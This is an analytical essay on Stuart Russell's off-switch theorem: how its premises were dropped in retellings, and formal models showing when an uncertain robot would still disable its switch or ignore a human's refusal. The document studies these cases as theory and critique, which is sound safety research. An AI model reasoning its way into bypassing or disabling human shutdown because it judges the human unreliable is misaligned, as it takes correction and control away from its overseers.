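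The claim is stronger on page 247, in the final chapter. "Machines designed in this way will defer to humans", Russell writes, and they "will allow themselves to be switched off". He immediately adds that "these initial results" are for a simplified and idealised setting, but this caveat doesn't mention the assumption that the human is rational. He also says he believes the results themselves will survive the transition to more realistic settings, which is more than he claimed on page 200.

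Russell's evidence is that colleagues had applied the same approach to self-driving cars, which are notoriously bad at four-way stops when it isn't clear who has the right of way. When the situation was treated as an assistance game, the car's solution was to back up slightly to show the human driver that it wasn't going to go first. None of the engineers had programmed this. The example is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful and unexpected ways of communicating with people, but it isn't evidence about shutdown, since nobody tries to switch the car off and the car has no reason to stop them.

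Between the two statements of confidence, Russell gives readers several reasons to doubt them. On pages 209 and 210 he asks whether AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, has the purpose of winning. It doesn't always choose a winning move, and once it calculates that it will lose whatever it does, it plays more or less at random. In such cases it might behave just like a machine whose only purpose was to give its opponent an exciting game. He concludes that discussions that start by assuming a robot has some purpose are fine for building intuition, but "cannot lead to theorems about real machines". He is discussing machines that design their own successors, but the remark also applies to the off-switch theorem, which starts by assuming that the robot's purpose is to maximise Harriet's utility.

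Chapter 9 is about real people. Russell imagines a computer a billion trillion trillion times faster than the world's fastest, and calculates that in a year it could list every possible sequence of eleven English words. A human life involves about twenty trillion choices of how to move, so nobody can come close to choosing the best sequence of them. When Lee Sedol played a move that guaranteed he would lose to AlphaGo, it would have been wrong to infer that he wanted to lose. A machine can't assume that a person is rational or that she knows her own preferences. Harriet may be convinced she hates durian fruit and then love it when somebody slips it into her salad.

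For the theorem to apply, Harriet only has to judge whether one plan is better for her than nothing, not choose the best possible life. She can often do that for a hotel booking, and the comparison with a rigid beam may be about right there. If the plan is to reorganise a country's energy supply over thirty years, the judgement is nearly as hard as the ones in chapter 9, and "much worse" seems the better description. Russell says that people's uncertainty about their own preferences causes no particular problems for his approach, because some algorithms already take it into account. That may be true of learning what people like, but the off-switch proof uses the premise that Harriet already knows what she likes.

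### What readers carry away

The best defence of Russell is that a book for a general audience has to simplify. He is honest about the assumptions where he makes the argument, and repeating all six premises at every mention of the off switch would be impractical. Technical writers shorten their results too. In the introduction to the 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include the condition that the human is "not too irrational", and in a remark after the first theorem they attribute deference to both the robot's uncertainty and the assumption that the human chooses effectively. In their conclusion they omit the condition about the human, writing that agents uncertain about their utility function "have incentives to accept or seek out human oversight". But they claim only incentives there, while Russell tells general readers what machines *will* do. His prediction about behaviour also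 depends on someone building a machine that reasons as the model requires.

Still, a short summary can keep the main conditions. Wängberg and colleagues, listing ways to stop agents resisting shutdown, write that an agent that is uncertain about the utility function and believes that humans know it is "likely to defer decisions to humans when appropriate". Their sentence is no harder to read than the one on page 12, so simplicity alone doesn't explain why Russell left out the condition about humans. Readers are likely to remember the opening and closing chapters best, where he states the conclusion most strongly.

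*Book Review* (2020), a long and admiring piece on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, gives some idea of what an attentive reader took from the book. In its main example, an AI told to make paperclips starts turning the reviewer's dog into them, and he lunges to turn it off. The AI treats the lunge as evidence that it is doing something wrong and stays still, "happy to be turned off". The reviewer says he has skipped the mathematics, and he discusses how hard it would be to choose the AI's prior. But he doesn't mention that the AI must also trust him to know when to turn it off. That condition is easy to miss in this example because the human is so obviously right.

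Rohin Shah, who summarised the book in the *Alignment Newsletter* for people already familiar with AI safety, presents the result in much the same order as Russell. He first says, without conditions, that an AI unsure of the reward "will let itself be shut off". Further down, in a separate summary of the 2017 paper, he explains that this is guaranteed only if the human is perfectly rational and that otherwise "things get murkier".

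The difference affects one of Shah's own arguments. He thinks it would be extremely hard to build a completely correct model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. But he suggests the model may not need to be completely correct, because uncertainty makes the agent willing to be shut down, so people could fix mistakes in the model as they come up. He isn't sure this would be enough, and the theorem's conditions give a strong reason for doubt. Whether the agent accepts shutdown depends on the same model people would be trying to fix. If the model wrongly leads the agent to treat their attempts to switch it off as mistakes, the agent may have a reason to stop them from fixing it.

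## How talks, a textbook and later explainers shortened it

Russell had been presenting the off-switch result to audiences for nearly three years when *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019. In his talks and slides he usually includes the premise that the human chooses well, but he states it as a fact rather than as an assumption of the theorem. Some of the shortest versions, his own and other people's, leave it out. One of these, a sentence in the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, is false as worded.

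### The TED talk

In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) addressed a general audience at the TED conference in April, two months before he and his co-authors posted the final version of their paper. He showed a laboratory robot with a big red off switch on its back and asked whether the robot would let anyone use the switch. If the robot's objective is to fetch coffee, it disables the switch. If it is uncertain about the objective, Russell has it reason that a human might switch it off, "but only if I'm doing something wrong". The robot doesn't know exactly what counts as wrong but doesn't want to do it, so it lets the human switch it off.

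Russell later made much the same argument in chapter 7 of the book, and in both places he presents one of the theorem's assumptions as the robot's own conclusion. He also said that the incentive is "directly tied to the degree of uncertainty about the underlying objective", which is true for the bell-shaped priors in the paper but not for every prior.

He then mentioned a theorem that such a robot is "provably beneficial", and told the audience that they would be "provably better off with a machine that's designed in this way than without it". This is easy to prove for the one-round game. If the robot defers and the human is rational, she gets *U* when *U* is positive and zero otherwise. Without the robot she gets zero, so she is never worse off for having it, even if its prior is inaccurate, as long as it defers.

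Harriet is guaranteed not to lose only if the argument's premises hold. Suppose Robbie is wrongly sure that a hotel is worth at least 10 to her, when it is worth −20. He has no reason to wait for her answer, and if he books without asking, she is 20 worse off than if she had no robot. Or suppose he does ask, but each question takes up time worth 2 to her, so she loses 2 whenever she says no. Robbie can still expect her to gain 16 on average from the hotel worth between −40 and +60, but he can no longer promise that she won't lose. Russell did tell the audience that this was "a very simple example" and a first step.

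The talk also differs from the game in its timing. Russell describes a human who switches off a robot that is already doing something wrong. In the game, the robot proposes its plan and waits, so a refusal comes before any harm and the payoff for "off" can be exactly zero. Suppose instead that Robbie starts booking the −40 to +60 hotel immediately, and Harriet can stop him only after he has paid a deposit worth 15 to her. She will now stop him only if the hotel is worth less than −15. Leaving her the switch is worth about 13 to him, against 10 for disabling it, so the delay has reduced his incentive to leave it from 8 to about 3.

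Russell adds that once the robot is off, it learns that "what it did wasn't right". That may be useful over a longer period, but the game ends at shutdown, so this learning adds nothing to the incentive in the theorem.

### What Russell said when asked

After the talk, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own programming. Russell replied that people want the robot to learn more about their objectives, and that it will become more certain only "as it becomes more correct". He said the evidence is there and the robot is "going to be designed to interpret it correctly". His example of evidence that needs careful reading was books, which are mostly about kings, princes and elite white men. He didn't address the part about rewriting its programming.

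The answer presents a design goal as a prediction. A robot that misjudges what evidence means can become more certain without becoming more correct. Robbie, for instance, raised the probability that Harriet prefers a window seat from 40 to 73 per cent after seeing her accept one without looking at the seat map. If she was just tired and would have taken any seat, her choice told him nothing about her preference, yet seeing her do the same on a second flight would make him 91 per cent sure.

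Anderson then suggested a hard-wired rule that the robot complies whenever any human tries to switch it off. "Absolutely not," said Russell. "That would be a terrible idea." He gave the example of a small child alone in a self-driving car and explained that the machine must allow for a passenger's poor judgement: "The more rational the person, the more willing you are to be switched off."

Russell left this condition out of the talk itself but stated it plainly in his answer, in a few seconds. It changes what the audience should conclude, because the robot that accepts shutdown out of uncertainty in the talk now first decides how far to trust the person at the switch, and may refuse. Russell deliberately rejected Anderson's rule, which would have given people the unconditional control that most of them probably expect of an off switch.

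### Slides, from 2017 to 2020

Three months before the TED talk, Russell had distinguished between two theorems in his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, which are on the Future of Life Institute's website. The slides present the off-switch theorem as a settled result: "it's in the robot's interest to allow it". They label another theorem, that the human is "provably better off with the robot", as "desired". To reach this second theorem, Russell planned to define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, prove that the human gains, and then "move the theoretical framework gradually towards reality".

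At TED he said, in nearly the same words, that he and his colleagues could already prove that people would be better off. The two statements can be consistent if the theorem in the talk is the easy one about a single round, while the desired theorem covers machines of any ability in something closer to the real world. But the TED audience had just heard about superintelligent machines, so many of them probably assumed the proof was about those.

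The fullest of the short versions is in another set of slides from the same month, Russell's *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*. Russell draws the game and plots the robot's uncertainty against the human's "suboptimality", so that viewers can see that both matter. He also compares the theorem to the "non-negative value of information", a standard result in decision theory which says that someone who can look at free evidence before choosing never expects to do worse by looking. In the game, the human's decision is the evidence. The comparison is helpful because it shows that the theorem assumes the evidence is free and the robot knows how to read it. Among current research topics, Russell lists safety margins for a robot that "may be unaware of some dimensions of U", meaning it has left out something people care about.

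Even here, Russell states the crucial premise without qualification, writing in both sets that the human "will only switch off the robot if that leads to better outcomes". Yet when he introduces assistance games, he writes that the human "knows" the value function (the quotation marks are his) and "usually" acts according to it. If she only usually acts on her values, she will sometimes switch off a robot that was about to help her.

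Russell (2019) comes closest to the popular claim in slides uploaded in February 2019. After explaining that a robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its switch, he writes, "A robot with uncertainty about objective won't behave this way". On the next slide, he shows the game and states that the robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off. He does not mention how the human chooses on either slide.

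In September 2020, Russell's slides for *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* repeated the reasoning from the TED talk, with "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial" underneath. The slides list "Non-rational humans" under "Extending the basic theory", next to applications such as self-driving cars. This placement fairly reflects the order in which researchers are working, but it is misleading about the off switch, because human error can reverse the result as well as complicate it.

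In the 2020 slides, Russell also writes "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" about social media algorithms that maximise clicks, and "The better the AI, the better the outcome!" about his new model. The second slogan is true of a machine solving the right assistance game. But if its designers have given it a bad model of how people choose, greater ability will make it better at pursuing the wrong thing, as with the social media algorithms.

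### The textbook's "if and only if"

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Russell and Norvig, is the standard university textbook in the field. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem*, pointed out how prominent the alignment problem had become in the 2020 edition. Russell and Norvig now discuss the problem in their introductory material and in their own voice, whereas the previous edition had only mentioned such worries. In the first chapter, they tell students that chapter 16 shows that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective".

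Commenters under the post objected to the "only if". One said designers can easily give a machine an incentive to accept shutdown without making it uncertain about its objective, by rewarding it for shutting down or heavily penalising it for staying on. Another said that a penalty meant to limit an AI's side effects can also make it accept shutdown in some situations, without any model of the human. The first commenter called the technical wording "actively deceitful", arguing that nobody could have proved such a claim about machines in general.

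Others defended the sentence as a summary of what the chapter proves. One argued that a machine that is certain about the human objective is also certain that it knows best, so it has no reason to let anyone stop it unless people simply want it off. Another looked up the proof and found the hotel example, with the same integrals as in *Human Compatible*. That commenter thought the example was fine for introducing the topic, but objected that the sentence in chapter 1 sounds as if it applies to all machines.

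In the wording that came out of this discussion, Chapter 16 analyses *an* incentive for a player in an assistance game to let people switch it off, and this particular incentive is positive if and only if the player is uncertain about the human objective. This deals with the objection because the wording no longer rules out other reasons for a machine to accept shutdown, such as a penalty or a belief that people enjoy pressing buttons.

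But the "if" half is wrong too, and the rewording keeps it. A robot in an assistance game that can't tell +10 from +60 is uncertain about the human objective, yet its incentive to defer is zero. The chapter's proof supports a different claim, that deferring beats acting if and only if Robbie isn't certain that Harriet likes the plan. If he can also switch himself off, an accurate sentence would be that a robot facing a human who always chooses rightly has a positive incentive to defer to her if and only if it thinks its plan could be good for her and could be bad. That sentence is short enough for a first chapter, though it still assumes that asking has no downside and that the robot has no other source of information.

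One commenter suggested that Russell may have meant the "only if" to describe what is desirable, and recalled hearing him say that an AI should prevent its own shutdown when it is sure enough that doing so is for the best. The commenter was recalling a few informal remarks, so this isn't strong evidence, but it fits Russell's answer to Anderson, in which he didn't want a machine that always complies.

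### Russell's statements since 2021

Russell has since been somewhat more guarded. In the abstract of an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he writes that uncertainty about the objective leads to behaviour that is "more robust, controllable, and deferential". The word "more" matters because a machine can be more deferential than one with a fixed objective and still sometimes override people.

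In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a July 2024 talk to AI safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that "under certain assumptions we can prove" that people will be happy with a machine that solves an assistance game. He didn't list the assumptions, and he still described the machines as "happy to be switched off", but he named several unsolved problems. When the players can't see everything, the game can fail in ways that the original model doesn't include. Researchers also need to understand the "sub rationality" of real people, and to prevent machines from manipulating people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He hopes that several machines helping people at once won't interfere with each other, but calls this a folk theorem that nobody has properly formulated or proved.

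In the same talk he proposed that regulators demand proof, before release, that a system won't cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission. Regulators might also require an off switch "as a backup". So he doesn't rely on the machine's incentives alone, though someone who knows only the TED talk might think he does.

His comments on existing systems are much gloomier. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, quotes him as saying "We do not know how to control these systems". In October 2026, after OpenAI had decided not to release the model it planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra, The Information interviewed him for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, he regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. He thinks it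 leads people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. If he is right, some uncertainty about people's preferences will always remain, but the theorem requires a more specific doubt about whether the plan in question is good or bad for them.

### Retellings by other people

Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which reports Russell's February 2025 talk in Oxford, preserves more of the argument than most accounts. In it, the machine "will defer to the human's judgment since the human knows more", and asks permission for anything that might be undesirable to her. Cheng thus includes the human's knowledge and the chance that the plan is bad, but omits the condition that she must also act on what she knows. Cheng adds that the machine defers "half the time", a figure with no basis in the theorem. In the game,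 a robot with a positive incentive to defer always does so, and how often Harriet then says no depends on the plans.

Students face the same difficulty with Russell's own papers. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of class slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, presents the off-switch problem with the note "CIRL can solve this problem". The slides explain that the robot understands that the human will turn it off to stop it acting against human values. Four slides later, they list as an obstacle to the approach that people's actions don't always reflect their values. This is a direct objection to the explanation, but the slides don't connect the two.

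A summary of Russell's Reith Lectures turns the machine's incentive to accept shutdown into a duty. The BBC broadcast the fourth lecture, on keeping control of AI, on 22 December 2021, as UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021) announced. In June 2022, the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'* listed his design principles and said under the second that the machine "must always allow itself to be switched off, in case it is the problem". This is close to the rule that Anderson proposed and Russell called a terrible idea, yet the next item in the list is a warning that people may be mistaken or act in bad faith. The writer may have read a principle for designing machines as a rule for machines to follow, which Russell warns against in the book.

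Marketing for *Human Compatible* makes the largest promise. According to the blurb on the website of the Leigh Bureau, a speakers' agency, the new approach would allow people to create machines that are "provably deferential and provably beneficial". In the book, Russell calls "provably beneficial" an aspiration. According to Expanding.mind, an online mind map of the book, machines that are unsure of human preferences "defer, ask permission, and accept correction". This is hardly a distortion, since it closely follows what Russell writes on page 12.

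You On AI's *Stuart Russell*, an undated entry in an online field guide, is one of two reference pages that are several steps removed from the paper. It correctly explains that a human reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine was about to do something unwanted. It mentions that the proof holds "under the right conditions" but doesn't name them, and goes on to describe safety as "a mathematical property of the system". The off-switch theorem can't prove that, because one of its main premises is about whether the person at the switch chooses well, and examining the machine won't show whether she does.

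The other page, on Longterm Wiki, gets the result wrong. Its machine-written summary of the 2017 paper describes an agent that is uncertain about its utility function as one that "will be indifferent to shutdown". This contradicts the paper's abstract, reproduced just above the summary, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a robot needs to be uncertain to *want* to preserve its off switch. In their model, the indifferent robot is the one that is certain of its plan's value and faces a rational human. The mistake matters because indifference was the flaw in earlier proposals that the paper set out to improve on.

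### The accounts compared

The table covers three of the theorem's premises: that the human chooses well, that the plan may be bad for her, and that the game has only one round. A premise counts as stated even when the account presents it as a fact. For comparison, the table includes the newsletter in which Rohin Shah first gave a one-line version and then set out the conditions.

| Account | Date and audience | Words used | Stated | Missing |
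|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, *Provably Beneficial AI* | January 2017, slides | "it's in the robot's interest to allow it" | Human chooses well | Plan may be bad; one round |
| Russell, *A Brief Summary* | January 2017, technical slides | The same | Human chooses well; one round | Plan may be bad |
| Russell, TED talk | April 2017, general public | "I should let the human switch me off" | Human chooses well; plan may be bad | One round |
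| Russell, slides on the switch | February 2019 | "won't behave this way" | One round | Human chooses well; plan may be bad |
| Blurb for the book | 2019 book, buyers and event organisers | "provably deferential" | None | All three |
| Shah, newsletter | On the book's publication, AI safety readers | "will let itself be shut off" | All three, further down | None |
| Russell and Norvig, chapter 1 | 2020, students | "if and only if it is uncertain" | None | All three |
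| Russell, *How Not to Destroy the World* | September 2020, slides | "allow self to be switched off" | Human chooses well; plan may be bad | One round |
| World Socialist Movement | June 2022, general readers | "must always allow itself to be switched off" | Plan may be bad | Human chooses well; one round |
| Russell, *What If We Succeed?* | July 2024, researchers | "happy to be switched off" | Unnamed "assumptions" | All three |
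| Rose-Hulman, class slides | November 2024, students | "CIRL can solve this problem" | Human chooses well; plan may be bad | One round |
| Cheng, report of a talk | February 2025 talk, academic readers | "will defer to the human's judgment" | Human knows more; plan may be bad | She acts on it; one round |
| Expanding.mind, central thesis | Undated, general readers | "defer, ask permission, and accept correction" | None | All three |
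| You On AI | Undated, general readers | "corrigibility becomes a theorem" | Human chooses well; plan may be bad | One round |
| Longterm Wiki | Undated, AI safety readers | "indifferent to shutdown" | None | All three |

Of these three premises, the accounts most often omit the single round, which is missing from twelve of the fifteen. Eight omit the chance that the plan is bad. Seven omit the human's good judgement and Cheng gives half of it, which is fewer omissions than the popular claim would suggest. Nearly everyone who includes good judgement treats it as an ordinary fact about people. The exception is Shah, who tells readers what happens when that assumption is false. The accounts vary widely in length, and some are only a line or a slide, so the counts don't measure how common each omission is among explainers in general.

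None of the fifteen accounts states that asking must have no downside or that the human's decision must be the robot's only source of information. In the TED talk, as in the book, Russell offers the "massive amount of data" about human behaviour as a reason for optimism, and the Rose-Hulman students repeat the point. But such data can weaken a machine's reason to wait for Harriet's decision.

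## If the human makes mistakes or knows less than the robot

The theorem assumes that Harriet's answer is always right and that Robbie is sure of this, which gives him a reason to wait for it. If she can be wrong, his reason to wait depends on how often she errs, in which direction, and how confident he was before he asked. Even a perfectly rational person can misjudge a plan if she can't see what it would do.

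### Errors that fade as the stakes rise

In the second half of their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the rational human with a *noisily rational* one, who sometimes errs but does so less often the more is at stake. She allows a plan of utility *U* with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*U*/β</sup>)

The number β measures how unreliable the human is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her choice comes closer to a coin toss. If β is 10, she wrongly refuses about 27 per cent of plans worth 10, but less than 1 per cent of plans worth 50.

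The paper's Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer for a robot whose prior is bell-shaped, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

C is a correction, in which Harriet overrules Robbie's best guess. She switches him off if μ is positive, since his best guess is then to act, and lets the plan go ahead if μ is negative. The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is what he would expect to lose by deferring if her corrections were unrelated to the merits of the plan.

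The first term is the value of the information in her choice. The slope π′ is the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow a plan as its utility rises, and E[π′] is the average of that slope over Robbie's prior. If the slope is zero, he learns nothing from her choice. The variance σ² measures how uncertain he is about the plan's utility. The value of her good judgment rises with that uncertainty and is very small when he has almost no doubt.

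The proof uses a standard identity for bell-shaped distributions, E[*U* × π(*U*)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. The left side is the value of deferring. Subtracting the value of the best alternative, which is μ if μ is positive and zero otherwise, gives the formula. Robbie should therefore never defer if E[π′] is negative, meaning that Harriet, on average, refuses better plans more often. If μ is zero, the term containing μ vanishes, so any noisily rational human is worth consulting, however unreliable.

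Suppose, for illustration, that μ and β are both 10. If σ is 20, the first term is about 5.6 and the second about 3.5, so Δ is about 2.1, roughly half of what it would be with a rational Harriet. If σ is 5, the first term falls to about 0.5 and the second to about 2.8, so Δ is about −2.3 and Robbie acts without asking. With a rational Harriet, he would still have deferred, but Δ would have been only 0.04.

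The paper's own example, which resembles Russell's, is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The car has little doubt about what it should do, so σ is small. The toddler would struggle to understand a problem with the driving, let alone respond to it, so β is large. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it rests on the toddler's limited reasoning.

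The toddler example fits the model badly, though few people would disagree with its conclusion. A noisily rational person becomes more reliable as the stakes rise, whereas a toddler is no better at judging a skid on ice than a wrong turn. The formula also uses the car's own estimates of σ and β, so a car that misjudged a competent adult would reach the same answer.

### A hotel and a misleading answer

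Neth reaches a similar result without a bell-shaped prior. He returns to the hotel that Robbie thinks is worth between −10 and +90 to Harriet, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to an infallible Harriet is worth 40.5. Neth then supposes that Harriet gives the wrong answer with a small probability ε, whether she would like the hotel or dislike it.

This can happen even if Harriet is rational. Robbie may mishear her over a noisy line, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or saying no for strategic reasons. Robbie's decision depends on how likely he thinks such things are, so he might bypass Harriet even if she never errs, because he wrongly believes that she does.

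Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Neth gets the same limit given earlier for this hotel. Robbie does better not to ask once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

Suppose ε is 2 per cent and Robbie hears a no. By Bayes' rule, he should now be about 84 per cent sure that Harriet would dislike the hotel. But booking it still has a positive expected utility of about 2.8, because the hotels she dislikes are worth −5 on average and the ones she likes are worth 45. This differs from the popular account, in which a robot stops if it takes a hand on the switch as a sign that it is doing something wrong. Robbie has a reason to book the hotel even though he correctly infers that Harriet probably doesn't want it.

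Neth reconciles this with the rule that free information never hurts by arguing that a robot that defers hears Harriet's answer and also gives up the option of ignoring it. At ε = 2 per cent, hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Robbie would book whatever she said. Being bound by the answer is worth 39.68. A robot can therefore be willing to listen and still have a reason to disable the switch.

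A designer might try to build a robot that assigns zero probability to the human giving misleading answers. Neth doubts that anyone would use it for important work, since understanding people includes knowing that they sometimes mislead. For example, he says such a robot would be seriously handicapped at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals.

### How much error the robot will tolerate

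Rearranging the earlier limit on a constant error rate separates the robot's confidence from what is at stake. Let *p* be the robot's probability that its plan is good, *g* the average gain if it is good and *h* the average harm if it is bad. A robot that would otherwise act defers only if

ε / (1 − ε) < (1 − *p*)*h* / (*pg*)

None of the papers states the rule in this form. The left side is the odds that the human errs, and the right side is the robot's expected loss from bad outcomes divided by its expected gain from good ones.

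The table shows the value of asking in the hotel example from Russell's book, where the limit is about 31 per cent, and in Neth's example. Neither Russell nor Neth gives these values, which follow from the same comparison of expected utilities.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Asking about the −40 to +60 hotel (booking at once: 10) | Asking about the −10 to +90 hotel (booking at once: 40) |
|---|---|---|
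| 0% | 18 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 17.7 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 28.2 |
| 35% | 8.9 | 26.2 |

Harriet is wrong one time in ten in both cases, but she is well worth asking about the first hotel and not worth asking about the second, because Robbie is more confident about the second. How reliable people must be for a robot to accept their control therefore depends on how sure the robot is. When the average gain and the average harm are equal, the robot defers only if Harriet is less likely to be wrong than its plan is to be bad. For any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough stops deferring.

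The rule also gives Russell some support, because even a confident robot should ask if the possible harm is very large compared with the possible gain. Suppose the robot is 99.9 per cent sure of its plan, but a bad outcome would do a thousand times as much harm as a good one would do good. The right side is then about 1, and the robot should consult anyone who is right more often than wrong. Neth's limit is so low partly because his Robbie stands to gain 45 on average from a good hotel and lose only 5 from a bad one. A robot that recognised the chance of a catastrophe would tolerate much more human error, though its prior would have to include the catastrophe at roughly its true size.

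Wängberg and colleagues had already generalised the game further, because they thought bell-shaped priors and the noisily rational formula were often unnatural assumptions. They let Harriet misjudge good plans at one rate and bad plans at another. To use standard game theory, they treat a human who errs as a rational player whose preferences are sometimes the opposite of her real ones, so in those cases she is in effect playing against the robot.

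Their result is easy to state with the earlier abbreviations, in which *G* is the expected gain and *L* the expected loss, each already including its probability. If Harriet refuses good plans at a rate ε₁ and approves bad ones at a rate ε₂, Robbie prefers deferring to acting when

ε₁*G* < (1 − ε₂)*L*

This follows from the proof of the paper's main theorem. The printed corollary uses the probability that the human is right about good plans, with a minus sign in front, where it should use the probability that she is wrong about them. As printed, it would mean that a robot never has a reason to prefer acting to deferring, whatever the human is like.

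Whether Robbie asks Harriet depends on which kind of error she makes. For the −10 to +90 hotel, booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Harriet is cautious, never approving a bad hotel but turning down one good hotel in twenty, asking her is worth about 38.5, so Robbie books without asking. If she is lenient, never refusing a good hotel but approving half of the bad ones, asking her is worth 40.25, so he asks. Robbie therefore has a reason to bypass the cautious Harriet, even though people who worry about AI would probably rather have her at the switch.

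It also matters which decisions she gets wrong. Neth's Harriet is as likely to refuse a wonderful hotel as a mediocre one, while a noisily rational Harriet makes most of her mistakes about hotels that hardly matter to her. For the same −10 to +90 hotel, with β at 5, the noisily rational Harriet errs in about 6 per cent of cases overall, far above Neth's limit, but asking her is worth about 40.2, so Robbie still asks. If she made mistakes at the same overall rate regardless of the stakes, asking would be worth only about 37.9. On this calculation, he will accept an error rate of almost 8 per cent from the noisily rational Harriet, compared with 1.2 per cent from Neth's.

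Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say only that human decisions are complex and that they are considering a very simple kind of error, in which people err less when more is at stake. This seems right for someone choosing between similar hotels, who thinks harder when the choice matters more. It seems wrong for large and unfamiliar plans, where people may err more because so much is involved. If errors are concentrated in those cases, they will do more damage than errors at a constant rate would, and those are also the cases in which people have most reason to want a working switch.

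### Should a robot obey someone who errs?

One could reply that none of this is a fault, because a robot that cares about Harriet's interests shouldn't always do as she says if she is wrong often enough. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) develops this reply in detail. In its model, a human gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot decides whether to follow each one. The human knows her own preferences, and the robot has to infer them from her orders.

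"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a blindly obedient robot with one that estimates a human's preferences from all her orders so far and then does whatever is best according to the estimate. The second robot's autonomy advantage is how much more reward it earns on average than the obedient one. The paper proves that the best possible robot never has a negative advantage on average, and that it is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they are the best ones. If the human is less rational, the robot's advantage is eventually larger, but it takes longer to reach because her orders are worse evidence of her preferences.

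The advantage comes from having many orders to compare. If Harriet has chosen quiet hotels on nineteen trips and then orders a room above a nightclub, Robbie may be right that she misread the listing. In the off-switch game, he gets only one answer and has only his prior to compare it with.

The proofs assume that the robot's model of the human is correct, and Milli and colleagues also test what happens when it isn't. In their simulations, each round offers ten possible actions that differ in ten features. The human's preferences are randomly drawn weights on those features, and her orders are noisily rational. The robot uses the *maximum likelihood* estimate of her preferences, which is the set of weights that would make her orders most probable. Its model lacks some of the features she cares about in some runs and includes irrelevant ones in others.

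A robot whose model had extra features was more obedient than it would have been with the right model, and it still did better than if it had obeyed every order. A robot whose model lacked features was less obedient than it should have been, and it sometimes did worse than if it had followed orders. This makes sense because if Robbie's model leaves out dancing, the nightclub can only register as a mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of giving a robot too complex a model.

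They also found two advantages in the maximum likelihood estimate. A robot that uses it acts the same even if it is wrong about how noisy a noisily rational human is, whereas the actions of the theoretically best robot can change. The robot using the estimate also obeys the human's first order as long as there are some preferences for which that order would be best. They used this second property to test for missing features. For the first ten rounds, the robot obeys every order and checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to obey. If it often would not have, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one without the test.

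Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but they think it crucial that robots err on the side of obedience until then, because models of people are almost certain to be wrong. Designers who followed this advice would build in more obedience than a robot's own calculation of expected utility would justify. The recommendation is notable because three of the four authors also co-wrote the off-switch paper.

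Neth accepts that Robbie acts rationally when he bypasses a Harriet who might mislead him. An outsider may well approve if Robbie's prior is reasonable, but the same reasoning can look very bad if the prior is strange. Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly, and that specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. He grants that the robot still has an incentive to listen to people, but calls this "cold comfort" because the robot may then ignore them.

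A numerical example supports him. Suppose Robbie believes that a hotel is worth between −10 and +90 to Harriet, but for people like her the true range is −40 to +60. If she never errs, he still asks her and she gains 18 on average, so his bad prior does no harm. If she errs 5 per cent of the time and he knows it, he books without asking and she gains only 10 on average, whereas asking would have given her 16.7. Even this small error rate is enough for his bad prior to harm her.

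This objection applies only partly to the maximum likelihood robot. That robot doesn't use a prior over the possible preferences, so if Harriet refused the hotel, it would conclude that she dislikes it and would obey. But it still has a list of what she might care about, and the list can be wrong. The drawback of this obedience is that the robot would sometimes follow an order when everything else it knew suggested that she had made a mistake.

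Neth also considers the objection that robots might almost always defer, even if nobody can guarantee that they always will. He answers that a single failure could be catastrophic if the robot can change the world irreversibly, and that misleading signals about preferences seem too common to assume such failures would be very rare. He is right that Russell's aim of *provably* beneficial machines requires more than robots that usually defer. But he doesn't estimate how often a robot would refuse, and the rule above suggests that no general estimate is possible, because the frequency depends on the robot's confidence and what it stands to lose.

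### When the robot has seen something she hasn't

In all these cases Harriet at least has the relevant facts. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an off switch would be useful even with a robot that knew her preferences exactly, because she might know something about the world that it didn't. A very capable machine is at least as likely to know something she doesn't, since it may have more sensors and work faster. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, study a version of the game in which either player may know things the other doesn't.

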